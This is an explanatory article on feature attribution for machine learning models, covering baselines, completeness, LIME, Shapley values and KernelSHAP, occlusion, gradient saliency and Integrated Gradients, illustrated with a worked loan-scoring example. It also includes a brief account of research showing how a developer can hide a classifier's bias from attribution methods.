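# Feature attribution explanations: scores for each input feature, their signs and ranges, and the subsets drawn from them

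## What a feature attribution is

A feature attribution explains a single output of a machine learning model by giving each part of the input a number that measures how much that part contributed to the output. Suppose a model predicts from a patient's record that the patient has the flu. An attribution might give positive numbers to "sneeze" and "headache" and a negative number to "no fatigue", which counts as evidence against the diagnosis. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) used this example to introduce LIME, one of the best-known attribution methods. Such methods exist because many of the most accurate models, especially deep neural networks, have too many parameters for anyone to find the reasons for a prediction by inspecting the model itself.

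### The model, the output and the vector of scores

A model f takes an input x = (x₁, …, x_d) with d features, and the output being explained, f(x), must be a single number. For a regression model, that number is the prediction, such as a price or a credit score. A classifier produces one number for each class, so anyone seeking an explanation must choose a class and then choose between its logit and its probability. The logit is the raw score the network computes for the class, and the probability comes from rescaling all the logits so that they are positive and sum to one. The choice matters because a feature can raise the probability of one class just by lowering the logit of another. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) therefore begins its reporting checklist for attribution studies with the model and the exact output being explained.

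The attribution vector φ = (φ₁, …, φ_d) holds one score for each feature. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) defines an attribution method as any mapping from an input and a model to d real numbers. The definition does not require the numbers to be correct in any sense, and Taimeskhanov and Garreau add that the field has no consensus on what a "correct" explanation would be.

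The same input has a different vector for each class, because each class's output is a different function of that input. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) writes R^c for the vector that belongs to class c. Ribeiro and colleagues separately explained the three leading classes that Google's Inception network, an image classifier, gave for one photograph. These were electric guitar (probability 0.32), acoustic guitar (0.24) and Labrador (0.21). The guitar was acoustic, but the explanation for "electric guitar" picked out the fretboard, which made the mistake understandable. There is no reason to expect that region to score highly for "Labrador". With only two classes, whose probabilities sum to one, the second vector is usually the first with every sign reversed.

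### What counts as a feature

In a table, a feature is normally a column. In an image, it can be a single pixel or a group of pixels. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) treats a black-and-white image of height H and width W as a vector of H × W pixels, so a 100 by 100 image receives 10,000 scores. LIME divides the image into superpixels, which are patches of adjoining, similar pixels, and gives each patch one score, so there are fewer scores to read.

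The choice of features also limits what an attribution can express. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tone covers the whole picture, so listing which patches are present or absent cannot show what the model responds to.

A graph consists of nodes and the edges that join them, and each node usually carries attributes of its own. In a citation network the nodes are papers, the edges are citations and the attributes might record which words a paper contains. Any of these can be the feature:

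- **Nodes.** *Parallelizing Node-Level Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) explains the prediction for one node with a score for that node and a score for each of its neighbours.
- **Edges.** *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) treats the table of connections as the input. An edge then gets a score either from the gradient of the output with respect to that connection or from the change in output when the edge disappears.
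- **Node attributes.** *GNNExplainer* (2019) combines a small part of the graph with a small selection of node attributes.

Scores for pixels are not directly comparable with scores for superpixels, and the same is true of words and parts of words. For this reason, Sarpong and Commey ask authors to state how they grouped the input.

### Baseline, completeness and a loan example

A feature's contribution only makes sense relative to a baseline, which is a reference input x′, or a distribution of reference inputs, that the method compares with x. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) start from how people assign blame. When people blame an event on a cause, they have in mind what would have happened without that cause, and the baseline represents that case. For object recognition, they propose an all-black image as the baseline. Sarpong and Commey disagree,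 saying that an all-zero baseline is almost always wrong for images and that a blurred or average image is better.

Completeness is the property that the scores sum to the output minus the baseline output:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = f(x) − f(x′)

Other authors know the same property as efficiency, local accuracy or summation-to-delta.

An invented loan application shows both ideas at work. A lender's model computes a credit score from five columns, and the lender approves applications that score at least 0.45. The average applicant scores 0.60. One particular applicant scores 0.35. The model is linear, so it multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results together with a constant b:

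f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + … + w₅x₅

Subtracting the average applicant's score removes the constant, and what remains is a sum of five terms, each of which involves one feature only. The score of feature j is therefore

φ_j = w_j × (x_j − average of x_j)

| Feature | Score |
|---|---|
| Income | −0.10 |
| Debt ratio | −0.25 |
| Credit history | +0.15 |
| Missed payments | −0.08 |
| Number of accounts | +0.03 |
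| **Sum** | **−0.25** |

The debt ratio, for example, has a negative weight in this model, and the applicant's ratio is above average, so the product is negative. The five scores add up to −0.25, the difference between the average applicant's 0.60 and this applicant's 0.35, as completeness requires. They don't depend on the approval cutoff of 0.45, so they don't explain the 0.10 by which the applicant falls short of it.

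*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) assumes that the features are independent and derives the same formula as a special case of SHAP, the paper's method for computing Shapley values. Shapley values come from a game theory rule for dividing a joint result among players. The paper gives b as the starting value, which is correct only if every feature averages zero. In general, the starting value is the average output, which is 0.60 here.

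Most models do not separate so neatly into a contribution from each feature. Sarpong and Commey take f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1), where the output is 1. Against the baseline (0, 0), two standard methods divide the credit equally and return (½, ½). Against the baseline (1, 0), one of them, Integrated Gradients, returns (0, 1), because only the second feature differs from the baseline. Both vectors are correct, but they describe different comparisons, and a reader who does not know the baseline cannot tell which comparison a vector describes.

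Completeness matters most where people use the model's output as a quantity. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a model that sets insurance premiums from credit features, where a customer could reasonably expect the scores to add up to the bill. But completeness constrains only the total, so any five scores that sum to −0.25 would satisfy it for the loan applicant. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a stronger negative result for methods that are both complete and linear. A method is linear if its scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their separate scores. For moderately rich classes of models, a condition neural networks easily meet, a complete and linear method can fail to beat random guessing when used to infer how the model behaves.

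The loan scores are local, since they concern one applicant. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over a whole dataset, and can be built by averaging the absolute values of the local scores over many applicants. *Decoding Functional Networks for Visual Categories via GNNs* (2026) uses both kinds on graphs of connections between brain regions. It has one set of edge weights shared by all samples, and separate edge scores for the logits of the classes "sports", "food" and "vehicle". Ancona and colleagues use these terms differently. For them, a "local" method measures the effect of tiny changes around the input, and a "global" method measures a feature's effect relative to a baseline, though both explain a single input.

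### Three forms of answer

Some methods return signed scores, like those in the loan table, where the sign shows whether a feature raised or lowered the output relative to the baseline. Ancona and colleagues note that image attributions usually show features that raise the output in red and those that lower it in blue. Signed scores leave out how features work together. The model x₁x₂ received (½, ½) above, and the model (x₁ + x₂)/2 receives the same vector at the same input and baseline, even though each feature adds a half by itself in the second model and neither adds anything without the other in the first. The vector also doesn't include a cutoff between features that matter and those that are negligible.

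Other methods return only nonnegative scores, or scores within a fixed range. The original saliency maps for images use the absolute value of the gradient. If the lender reported absolute values, credit history would have the second-largest score, 0.15, and readers could not tell that it helped the applicant. The scores would also sum to 0.61, which doesn't correspond to any difference between outputs. Ancona and colleagues left saliency maps out of their comparison because absolute values don't distinguish positive from negative evidence.

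Scores can keep their signs when they are scaled to a fixed range. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) scales its scores for the words of a sentence to between −1 and 1, and stresses that an important node may count against the class in question. Scaling does remove the unit, so if a method divides by the largest score, −1 may stand for a drop of 0.25 or 0.0025.

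The simplest answer is a subset of features with no numbers. For the loan this might be {debt ratio, credit history}. It is short and easy to read, but it omits the sign and size of each feature's contribution and the features' order, so the applicant could not tell from it that one of the two had helped. *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation* (2023) separates feature selection, which finds the features that matter for a decision, from attribution, which adds how much weight each one has. Usage elsewhere is looser. Afchar, Guigue and Hennequin (2021), in *Towards Rigorous Interpretations*, observe that people often present attribution itself as the selection of a relevant subset, and that definitions of "relevance" are not always consistent.

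On graphs, one procedure often produces both scores and a subset. According to the survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2022), some methods output only a subgraph, but most score every edge and then apply a threshold. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) also describes applying a threshold to soft masks, which give each feature a weight between 0 and 1. A hard mask needs no threshold because it contains only zeros and ones.

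### Other kinds of explanation

Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, sort explanations into function-based, attribution-based and example-based ones. A person can run a function-based explanation on an input to get a prediction, which can be compared with the model's. Examples include sets of if-then rules and surrogate models, which are simple models that imitate a complicated one. An example-based explanation consists of representative cases from the data, such as earlier loan applicants. An attribution is a vector of scores, and it gives no way to predict the result for the next applicant. Subhash and colleagues write that a common workaround is to keep the values of a chosen subset of features, reset the others to the baseline and run the original model on the modified input.

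LIME sits across this division. It makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a small linear model to the results, with more weight on the copies closest to the original. That linear model is a local surrogate, which Subhash and colleagues count as function-based. Its coefficients are also a list of scores, one for each feature, and Lundberg and Lee class LIME as an attribution method on that ground. They write the surrogate as

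g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_M z_M

where M is the number of features and each z is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. Whether LIME gives a function or an attribution thus depends on whether the user receives the fitted model or only its coefficients.

A counterfactual explanation is a changed input that would have led to a different result. Sarpong and Commey class counterfactuals, like rules and examples, as explanations but not as attributions, and the definitions of Subhash and colleagues do not mention them. For the refused applicant, a counterfactual would be a set of changes that adds at least 0.10 to the score, and the attribution is a poor guide to such changes. Bringing missed payments to the average would raise the score only to 0.43, still a refusal, even though that feature counted against the applicant. Improving credit history further could secure approval, even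 though its attribution is already positive.

### The model and the world

An attribution describes the model and does not by itself identify a cause in the world. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish the features that determine the label when the data are generated from the features that influence the model's prediction. They judge attributions against the second set, even when the model relies on a spurious correlation.

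Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, deliberately chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like. An attribution that marks the snow correctly describes this classifier, even though snow does not make an animal a wolf. The explanations were also useful, since 10 of 27 participants trusted the classifier before seeing them and 3 did afterwards.

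Sarpong and Commey list misreadings they found in published applied work. One is the belief that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the feature's score. In the loan model, a one-unit increase would change the prediction by the feature's weight, whereas the score is the weight times the applicant's distance from the average. The −0.25 for debt ratio means that the model's output is 0.25 lower than it would be with an average debt ratio and the same values in the other four columns. It does not mean that debt causes people to default, or predict what would happen if the applicant paid off a loan, which could also change the number of accounts and the credit history. Such claims need a causal model of borrowers, which the lender's formula does not contain.

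## Scores from removing features

The loan model's formula does not apply to most other models. For these, the most direct way to score a feature is to remove it, run the model again and record the change in the output. This requires no knowledge of the model's internals. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) counts 26 published methods that follow this procedure. They differ in how they remove features, which quantity they record (usually the output for one input, sometimes the model's error) and how they turn the recorded changes into an explanation.

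Most models cannot run with an input missing. The lender's formula, for example, needs five numbers. A method therefore usually replaces the removed value with something else, such as zero, a grey patch, the column's average or values taken from other inputs. The value function v(S) is the output when the features in S keep their real values and the method replaces all the others. It equals f(x) when every feature is present, and the baseline output, written v(∅), when none are. For the refused loan applicant, replacing missed payments with the average reproduces the −0.08 in the earlier table.

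Some replacements remove less than they appear to. Several image methods blur the region, but Covert and colleagues argue that blurring does not remove a large object such as a mountain. Other methods avoid replacement by training a separate model without the feature, but then the scores reflect differences between models instead of explaining a single model.

### Occlusion and double counting

Occlusion is the simplest form of removal for images. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used it in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* to test whether an image classifier finds the object in a photograph or relies on its surroundings. They slid a grey square across the photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered the face of a Pomeranian dog, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply, and if the ball in the picture stayed visible,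 the most probable label became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest activity in one of the network's last layers came from the text on the car, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel, so someone looking only at the internal activity would have wrongly concluded that the output depended most on the text.

The square moves in fixed steps from left to right and top to bottom, and the changes in output form a heat map. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) also describes a variant that fills the square with random pixels instead of grey. *Grad-CAM* (2016), a paper on a different kind of heat map, compares squares from 10 × 10 to 90 × 90 pixels and finds 35 × 35 a good compromise between sharp and smooth maps. The resulting maps reverse the usual colour scheme. Blue marks regions where covering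 lowers the score for "tiger cat", which are evidence for the class. Red marks regions where covering raises the score, perhaps because they contain something that resembles another class.

Occlusion removes one region at a time and therefore handles features that work together badly. Suppose a model has two features and gives these outputs for one input:

| Features present | Output |
|---|---|
| None | 0.2 |
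| Feature 1 only | 0.5 |
| Feature 2 only | 0.3 |
| Both | 0.9 |

Removing feature 1 from the full input lowers the output from 0.9 to 0.3, so its score is 0.6. Removing feature 2 lowers it from 0.9 to 0.5, so its score is 0.4. The scores sum to 1.0, but the two features together raise the output by only 0.7. Feature 1 alone adds 0.3 and feature 2 alone adds 0.1. The remaining 0.3 appears only when both are present, so removing either one loses all of it, and both scores include it.

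Features that can stand in for each other cause the opposite error. If a photograph contains two Pomeranians and either would be enough for the label, covering only one barely changes the model's output. Both dogs then get scores near zero, although the label depends on them.

### LIME

LIME removes many features at once, in many random combinations. Ribeiro and colleagues create the altered copies and fit the local surrogate in five steps:

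1. Divide the input into parts a person can recognise, such as words or superpixels.
2. Draw a random hard mask, with a one for each part that stays. The number of parts that stay is itself random.
3. Build the input that matches the mask, by greying out the superpixels or leaving out the words marked zero, and run the model on it.
4. Give the result a weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the altered input and the original and σ sets how fast the weight falls with distance.
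5. After many such masks, fit the linear surrogate, which predicts the output from the mask, with the smallest weighted squared error.

The linear model may use at most K parts, so that a person can read the result. LIME selects them with the Lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and then fits the coefficients of the chosen parts by ordinary least squares. Ribeiro and colleagues used K = 10 for images. On a laptop in 2016, explaining one prediction took under three seconds for a random forest with 1,000 trees, using 5,000 masks, and about ten minutes for the Inception network.

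In one example from the LIME paper, a text classifier separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words that have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The problem didn't lower the measured accuracy because the held-out posts came from the same flawed collection.

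The two-feature example has four possible masks. If each enters the fit once, and the weight halves for every missing feature, the weights are 1, ½, ½ and ¼. The fitted scores are then 0.50 and 0.30. They sum to 0.80, so they do not satisfy completeness, and the fitted line predicts 0.87 for the full input instead of 0.90. The scores also depend on σ, and nothing in the model being explained determines which weighting is right. When the weights fall very steeply, the scores approach 0.6 and 0.4, the same as removing one feature at a time. When all masks count equally, the scores are 0.45 and 0.25.

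Lundberg and Lee argue more generally that LIME's weights are a heuristic choice and that the resulting scores can fail completeness or consistency. Consistency requires that a feature's score not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of the other features.

Ribeiro and colleagues note that a linear model may fit poorly if the original model is strongly curved even close to the input, and they suggest reporting how well it fits the sampled masks. They consider the method fairly robust to random variation in the masks because distant samples carry little weight. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019), however, argues that fitting a LIME explanation involves several sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

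For tables, according to Covert and colleagues, LIME instead replaces a removed category with a different category, and a removed number with a value from a different range of the column. "Absent" therefore means "something other than the actual value". This differs from treating the value as unknown, because the replacement still depends on the actual value.

### The Shapley value

The Shapley value deals with double counting by averaging over the orders in which features could arrive. Start with no features present, add them one at a time, and credit each with the change in output when it arrives. The two-feature example has two orders:

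| Order of arrival | Credit to feature 1 | Credit to feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, then 2 | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| 2, then 1 | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 |
| **Average** | **0.45** | **0.25** |

The scores sum to 0.70, which is exactly the rise from 0.2 to 0.9. Each feature gets what it adds by itself (0.3 and 0.1) plus half of the 0.3 that needs both. For d features, where N is the set of all of them, the score of feature j is

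φ_j = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{j} of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

The first bracket is the fraction of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before j. The second bracket is the change in output when j is added to S.

Four axioms lead to this formula, and no other rule satisfies all of them:

- Efficiency, or completeness: the scores sum to v(N) − v(∅).
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every subset get the same score.
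- Dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any subset gets zero.
- Additivity: if the value function is the sum of two others, each feature's score is the sum of its scores for those two.

The axioms support the Shapley value only to the extent that a user wants all four. Symmetry is easy to justify because the example gives no reason to assign one feature more of the shared 0.3 than another. Additivity is mostly a mathematical convenience, and without it other ways of dividing the total become possible. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) rejects the approach on logical grounds, using a definition of relevance based on minimal sufficient subsets.

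Averaging over the orders makes no difference for the loan model, because each column adds the same amount in every order when averages replace the absent values.

### Two ways to fill in absent features

The axioms take the value function as given and do not say how to compute it. The most disputed choice is how to fill in the absent features. Suppose the number of accounts is absent from a loan application. The interventional approach takes it from applicants in general, whatever this applicant's other columns contain. The conditional approach takes it from applicants who resemble this one in the columns that are present. In symbols, where X is a random applicant, x_S holds the known values and X_rest holds the remaining columns:

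interventional: v(S) = average of f(x_S, X_rest)

conditional: v(S) = average of f(X), given that X_S = x_S

Sarpong and Commey state that the two agree only if the features are independent of each other. In real tables they rarely are.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show the consequence with a very small model. It has two columns of zeros and ones, and its output is simply the first column, so it never reads the second. In the data the columns are always equal, and each value occurs half the time. For the input (1, 1), the outputs and Shapley values are:

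| | Conditional | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| No column known | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Column 1 known | 1 | 1 |
| Column 2 known | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both known | 1 | 1 |
| **Score of column 1** | **0.25** | **0.5** |
| **Score of column 2** | **0.25** | **0** |

Under the conditional approach, if column 2 is 1, column 1 must be 1 as well, so the expected output rises to 1. Column 2 therefore gets half of the credit, even though the model never uses it. This is consistent with the dummy axiom because the axiom applies to the value function rather than the model, and column 2 changes the conditional value function.

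Janzing and colleagues conclude that the interventional approach is correct. They distinguish a property of the applicant from the number someone enters into the model. The entered numbers cause the output, regardless of how the real properties affect one another, so an explanation of the model should describe what happens when someone changes one entered number and leaves the rest alone. Averaging over the ordinary distribution of the remaining columns does this.

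Covert and colleagues argue instead that conditional removal is the only approach consistent with the standard rules of probability, and that it lets the scores be interpreted as the information each feature carries. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) mention redlining as a case where conditional removal is useful. A lender can discriminate by race without recording it, by using neighbourhood as a stand-in. If the model does not use race as an input, an interventional method gives race a score of zero, while a conditional method can give it a nonzero score.

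The choice of approach depends on the question. Interventional removal is needed to find out what the formula computes. Someone looking for discrimination by proxy may prefer conditional removal, as long as they do not read the score as evidence that the model uses the column. *Null importance* (2026) adds that a feature can be useless once all the others are known and still get a nonzero Shapley value, because it contributes to smaller subsets. It also proves that a feature's causal Shapley value, which is based on interventions, is zero if intervening on the feature never changes the expected output.

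Conditional scores also depend on which columns the analyst includes. Kumar and colleagues examine the effect of including an exact copy of a column. In the two-feature example, adding a copy of feature 2 changes the conditional scores from 0.45 for feature 1 and 0.25 for feature 2 to 0.50 for feature 1 and 0.10 for each copy. The combined score of the two copies is therefore 0.20, down from 0.25, although the model's outputs on real data are the same as before. If feature 2 is a protected characteristic and its copy is an innocuous column, fairness audits with and without the copy could report different numbers for the same model. One proposed remedy counts only orders in which causes come before their effects, so that a copy derived from another column gets zero. This requires knowledge of the causes, and Kumar and colleagues consider the scores' sensitivity to that knowledge a serious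 limitation.

Analysts who use a fixed baseline don't have to choose a distribution, but they must still choose the baseline. Zero may be reasonable for a pixel, but in a column that codes four categories as 0, 1, 2 and 3, it is one of the categories. In *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021) tested six ways of setting baselines with four attribution methods on five data tables. They replaced the highest-scoring features with noise and measured how much the classifier's performance fell. All four methods were very sensitive to the baseline, and no baseline was best in every case. Baselines based on the average of training examples generally did well. Baselines drawn uniformly from each column's range, or taken from the most distant example in the data, often did little better than random ones. Haug and colleagues suspect that these two produce values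 unlike the real data but did not test this explanation separately.

### The cost of 2^d subsets

Computing an exact Shapley value requires the model's output for every subset of the features. With d features there are 2^d subsets, which is 32 for the five features of the loan application, about a million for 20 columns and about 10³⁰ for 100 superpixels. With interventional removal, each output is an average over many runs of the model with different replacements for the removed features.

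One way out is to sample random orders of arrival and average the credits. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, is usually more economical. It uses the same kind of weighted regression as LIME but replaces LIME's heuristic weights. A mask with s of the d features present gets the weight

(d − 1) / [ C(d, s) × s × (d − s) ]

where C(d, s) is the number of masks with s features present. Lundberg and Lee prove that with these weights, and without LIME's limit on the number of features, the fitted coefficients are the Shapley values. With ten features, a mask that keeps or removes a single feature gets 70 times the weight of one that keeps five, because a feature's separate effect is easiest to see when the others are nearly all present or nearly all absent.

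The formula gives the empty and the full mask infinite weight, so the fitted line must pass through both outputs. In the two-feature example, this fixes the constant at 0.2 and the sum of the scores at 0.7. Scores of 0.3 and 0.1 would best fit the two masks with one feature present, but they add up to only 0.4, which is 0.3 too low. Since these two masks have equal weight, the regression splits the missing 0.3 equally between the scores and returns 0.45 and 0.25.

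This regression reduces computation only when it uses a sample of the 2^d masks. Lundberg and Lee found that KernelSHAP needed fewer model runs than sampling random orders did for similar accuracy. Computation is still a problem with very wide tables. Haug and colleagues had to restrict KernelSHAP to 400 examples on a table with 561 columns, and its scores became less useful as the number of columns grew.

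Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with conditional averages over the absent features, but KernelSHAP computes them as if the features were independent, which amounts to interventional removal. Janzing and colleagues argue that this approximation is better than the definition, and that researchers who try to improve SHAP by estimating conditional averages more accurately make it worse.

TreeSHAP computes SHAP values without sampling masks for decision trees and for models that add up many trees, such as random forests. By the additivity axiom, the score for a forest is the sum of the scores for its trees, and the score for a tree is the sum of the scores for its leaves. Whether an input reaches a leaf depends only on the few features on the path to it. The algorithm can also group subsets of these features by size instead of listing them one by one.

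The original form of TreeSHAP removes a feature by following both branches wherever the tree tests it. If a tree tests the debt ratio, and 70% of the training applicants went left and 30% went right, the output without the debt ratio is 0.7 times the left branch's output plus 0.3 times the right's. Covert and colleagues describe this as a rough approximation to the conditional approach. It cannot reproduce the score of 0.25 for the unread column in the example above, because a tree that never tests a column contains no information about how that column relates to the others. Kumar and colleagues note this limitation and also list an interventional version of TreeSHAP. Two analysts who both report "TreeSHAP values" may therefore have used different value functions.

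### Inputs unlike any real data

Replacing some values and keeping others can produce combinations that never occur in real data. Kumar and colleagues describe a table in which the third column is always the product of the first two. If the first two values are 2 and 3, the third must be 6, but interventional removal fills it with values from other rows, such as −1. No such input appears in the training data, so the model's output for it is weak evidence of how the model behaves on real cases, but that output still goes into the score.

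A dishonest developer can hide a classifier's bias from LIME and SHAP by exploiting their use of altered records, as Slack and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019). They built a classifier with a detector trained to distinguish real records from the altered ones that explanation methods create. The classifier makes biased decisions on records the detector identifies as real and follows a harmless rule on the rest. LIME and SHAP run the model mostly on altered records, so they mainly describe the harmless rule.

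One of the datasets was COMPAS, which contains records of criminal defendants. Its biased classifier based decisions on race. Both methods correctly ranked race as the most important feature when the detector was poor, but neither did when it was accurate. The deception began to affect SHAP when the detector's F1 score was about 0.45 (1 is perfect), a lower score than it needed to affect LIME. But the effect on SHAP grew gradually, and hiding the bias completely required a very accurate detector. *SHLIME* (2025), which concerns defences against this attack, plotted COMPAS records together with LIME's altered copies, and the two groups were clearly distinct.

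This matters most when an auditor relies on explanations of a model that someone else controls. An honest developer would not build such a detector, but their model's behaviour on impossible inputs can still distort its scores.

More realistic replacements would be harder for a detector to recognize. Conditional removal is meant to produce them, but for most models it requires a second model of how the columns relate, and errors in that model affect the scores. DLIME, a variant of LIME, instead uses only real records, fitting its linear model to a cluster of training examples near the input rather than to random alterations.

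*Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (Li and Ting, 2025) goes further and makes the use of unaltered data part of its definition of feature attribution. LIME and the usual approximations of SHAP do not meet this definition. Li and Ting acknowledge that those methods serve a different aim, understanding the model over all possible inputs, but consider that aim of limited practical use. Their own method, DFAX, scores features without removing any. It takes the model's predictions for a dataset and measures how common a feature's value is among inputs with the same predicted class, minus how common it is among the rest. They report better results and shorter running times than the competing methods across ten datasets.

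DFAX avoids impossible inputs, but if two columns are always equal and the model reads only one, DFAX must still give both the same score. This is because it uses only the data and the predictions, which are identical for both columns. It also evaluates one column at a time. If the model predicts "yes" exactly when two independent yes-or-no columns differ, and each value is equally common, both columns score zero, even though together they determine every prediction.

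## Scores from gradients and backward relevance rules

Scoring a 224 × 224 photograph by removing one pixel at a time takes a separate run of the model for each of its 50,176 pixels. In a neural network, scoring the pixels with a gradient takes much less computation. The gradient of an output is a list of slopes, one for each input value. Each slope is the rate at which the output changes as that value increases and the others stay fixed. Backpropagation, which developers also use to train neural networks, computes all the slopes in one backward pass from the output to the input.

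### The gradient as a score

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the gradient to explain a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. If a class score were a weighted sum of pixel values, the size of each weight would show how much the pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but near any one photograph x a linear function approximates it:

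f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + δ₁ × ∂f/∂x₁ + … + δ_d × ∂f/∂x_d

Here δ is a small change to the photograph, and the slopes ∂f/∂x_i are the weights. A colour pixel has red, green and blue values, so Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute value among the three slopes. The resulting saliency map shows the pixels where a small change would alter the class score most.

They expected these pixels to lie on the object, and tested this by using the maps to find objects. A standard segmentation program outlined the object, using pixels in the top 5% of the map as examples of the object's colours and pixels in the bottom 30% as examples of the background's. With five guesses per image, the method failed to locate the object in 46.4% of test images. The winner of that year's competition, which was trained on marked object locations, failed in 29.9%. The result shows that the gradients of the network behind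 the saliency maps contained information about location, even though the network was trained only on class labels. The segmentation program also contributed to the result.

The gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a feature, which differs from how much the feature contributes. In the loan model, the gradient for debt ratio is its weight, which is the same for every applicant, including one whose debt ratio is exactly average. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, found the same in a network trained on simulated data, where the outcome was X₁ + X₂ + X₃² + X₄ plus noise. The gradient gave X₁, X₂ and X₄ scores close to 1 in every row, whatever their values.

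### Saturation

The function f(x) = min(x, 1) rises with x until it reaches 1 and then stays flat, which is called saturation. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so the gradient gives x a score of 0, even though x is the only feature and raising it from 0 to 2 changes the output from 0 to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues use this example to show that gradients violate an axiom they call sensitivity. The axiom requires that if an input and a baseline differ in only one feature and have different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero score.

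Flat stretches are common in neural networks because many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The function above is 1 − ReLU(1 − x), a network with a single ReLU.

Removing one feature at a time doesn't solve the problem. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a network that computes min(x₁ + x₂, 1). At (1, 1), both slopes are zero, and setting either feature alone to zero leaves the output at 1. The photograph with two Pomeranians is a similar case.

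Multiplying each slope by the feature's value gives the method known as gradient × input:

φ_i = x_i × ∂f/∂x_i

For a linear model without a constant, gradient × input is exactly what each feature adds to the output relative to an input of zeros. It does not help with saturation, since an input of 2 times a gradient of 0 is still 0. The score can also jump. For ReLU(x − 10), it goes from 0 at x = 9.99 to 10.01 at x = 10.01, while the output rises only from 0 to 0.01.

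Gradient × input has an implicit baseline of zero, which does not always represent a black image. Simonyan and colleagues subtracted the average training image from every photograph before giving it to their network, so an input of zeros represented the average image.

### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues avoid saturation by averaging the slopes over the whole way from the baseline to the input. With a black baseline, this amounts to fading the photograph in from black and computing the gradient at each level of brightness. Their method, Integrated Gradients, gives feature i the score

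φ_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The integral is the average slope along the straight line between them, and the factor in front is the distance the feature moves. For min(x, 1), with input 2 and baseline 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average is ½, and ½ × 2 = 1, which is the full change in the output.

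Completeness follows from adding up small steps from x′ to x. A step of size dα moves each feature by (x_i − x′_i) dα and changes the output by the sum of these movements, each multiplied by the output's slope with respect to that feature. Over all the steps, these changes add up to f(x) − f(x′). A feature's score is the sum of its own contributions to these changes, so the scores also add up to f(x) − f(x′).

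A computer approximates the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to come within 5% of the integral, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend checking the sum of the scores against f(x) − f(x′) and adding steps if the two don't match.

They also applied the method to networks that predict whether a molecule is active against a biological target. For one molecule, pairs of bonded atoms accounted for 46% of the prediction and all other pairs for −3%, a breakdown that raw gradients cannot provide. In another network, several atoms in the same molecule had identical scores even though they were bonded to different atoms. This happened because a design flaw made the network treat atoms alike if they had the same type and the same numbers of each kind of bond.

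The formula also explains the two sets of scores for f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1). The slope for x₁ is x₂, and the slope for x₂ is x₁. Starting from (0, 0), both features rise together and each slope grows from 0 to 1, averaging ½, so the scores are (½, ½). These describe how the output rose when both features appeared. Starting from (1, 0), x₁ doesn't change, so its score is 0 whatever its slope. The slope for x₂ is 1 all the way, so the scores are (0, 1), which describe what x₂ added when x₁ was already there.

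For a photograph of a dog in a garden, the baseline could be a black image or a picture of the same garden without the dog. The garden can receive part of the credit for "dog" if the baseline is black, but its pixels get exactly zero if the baseline is the empty garden, because they are the same in both pictures.

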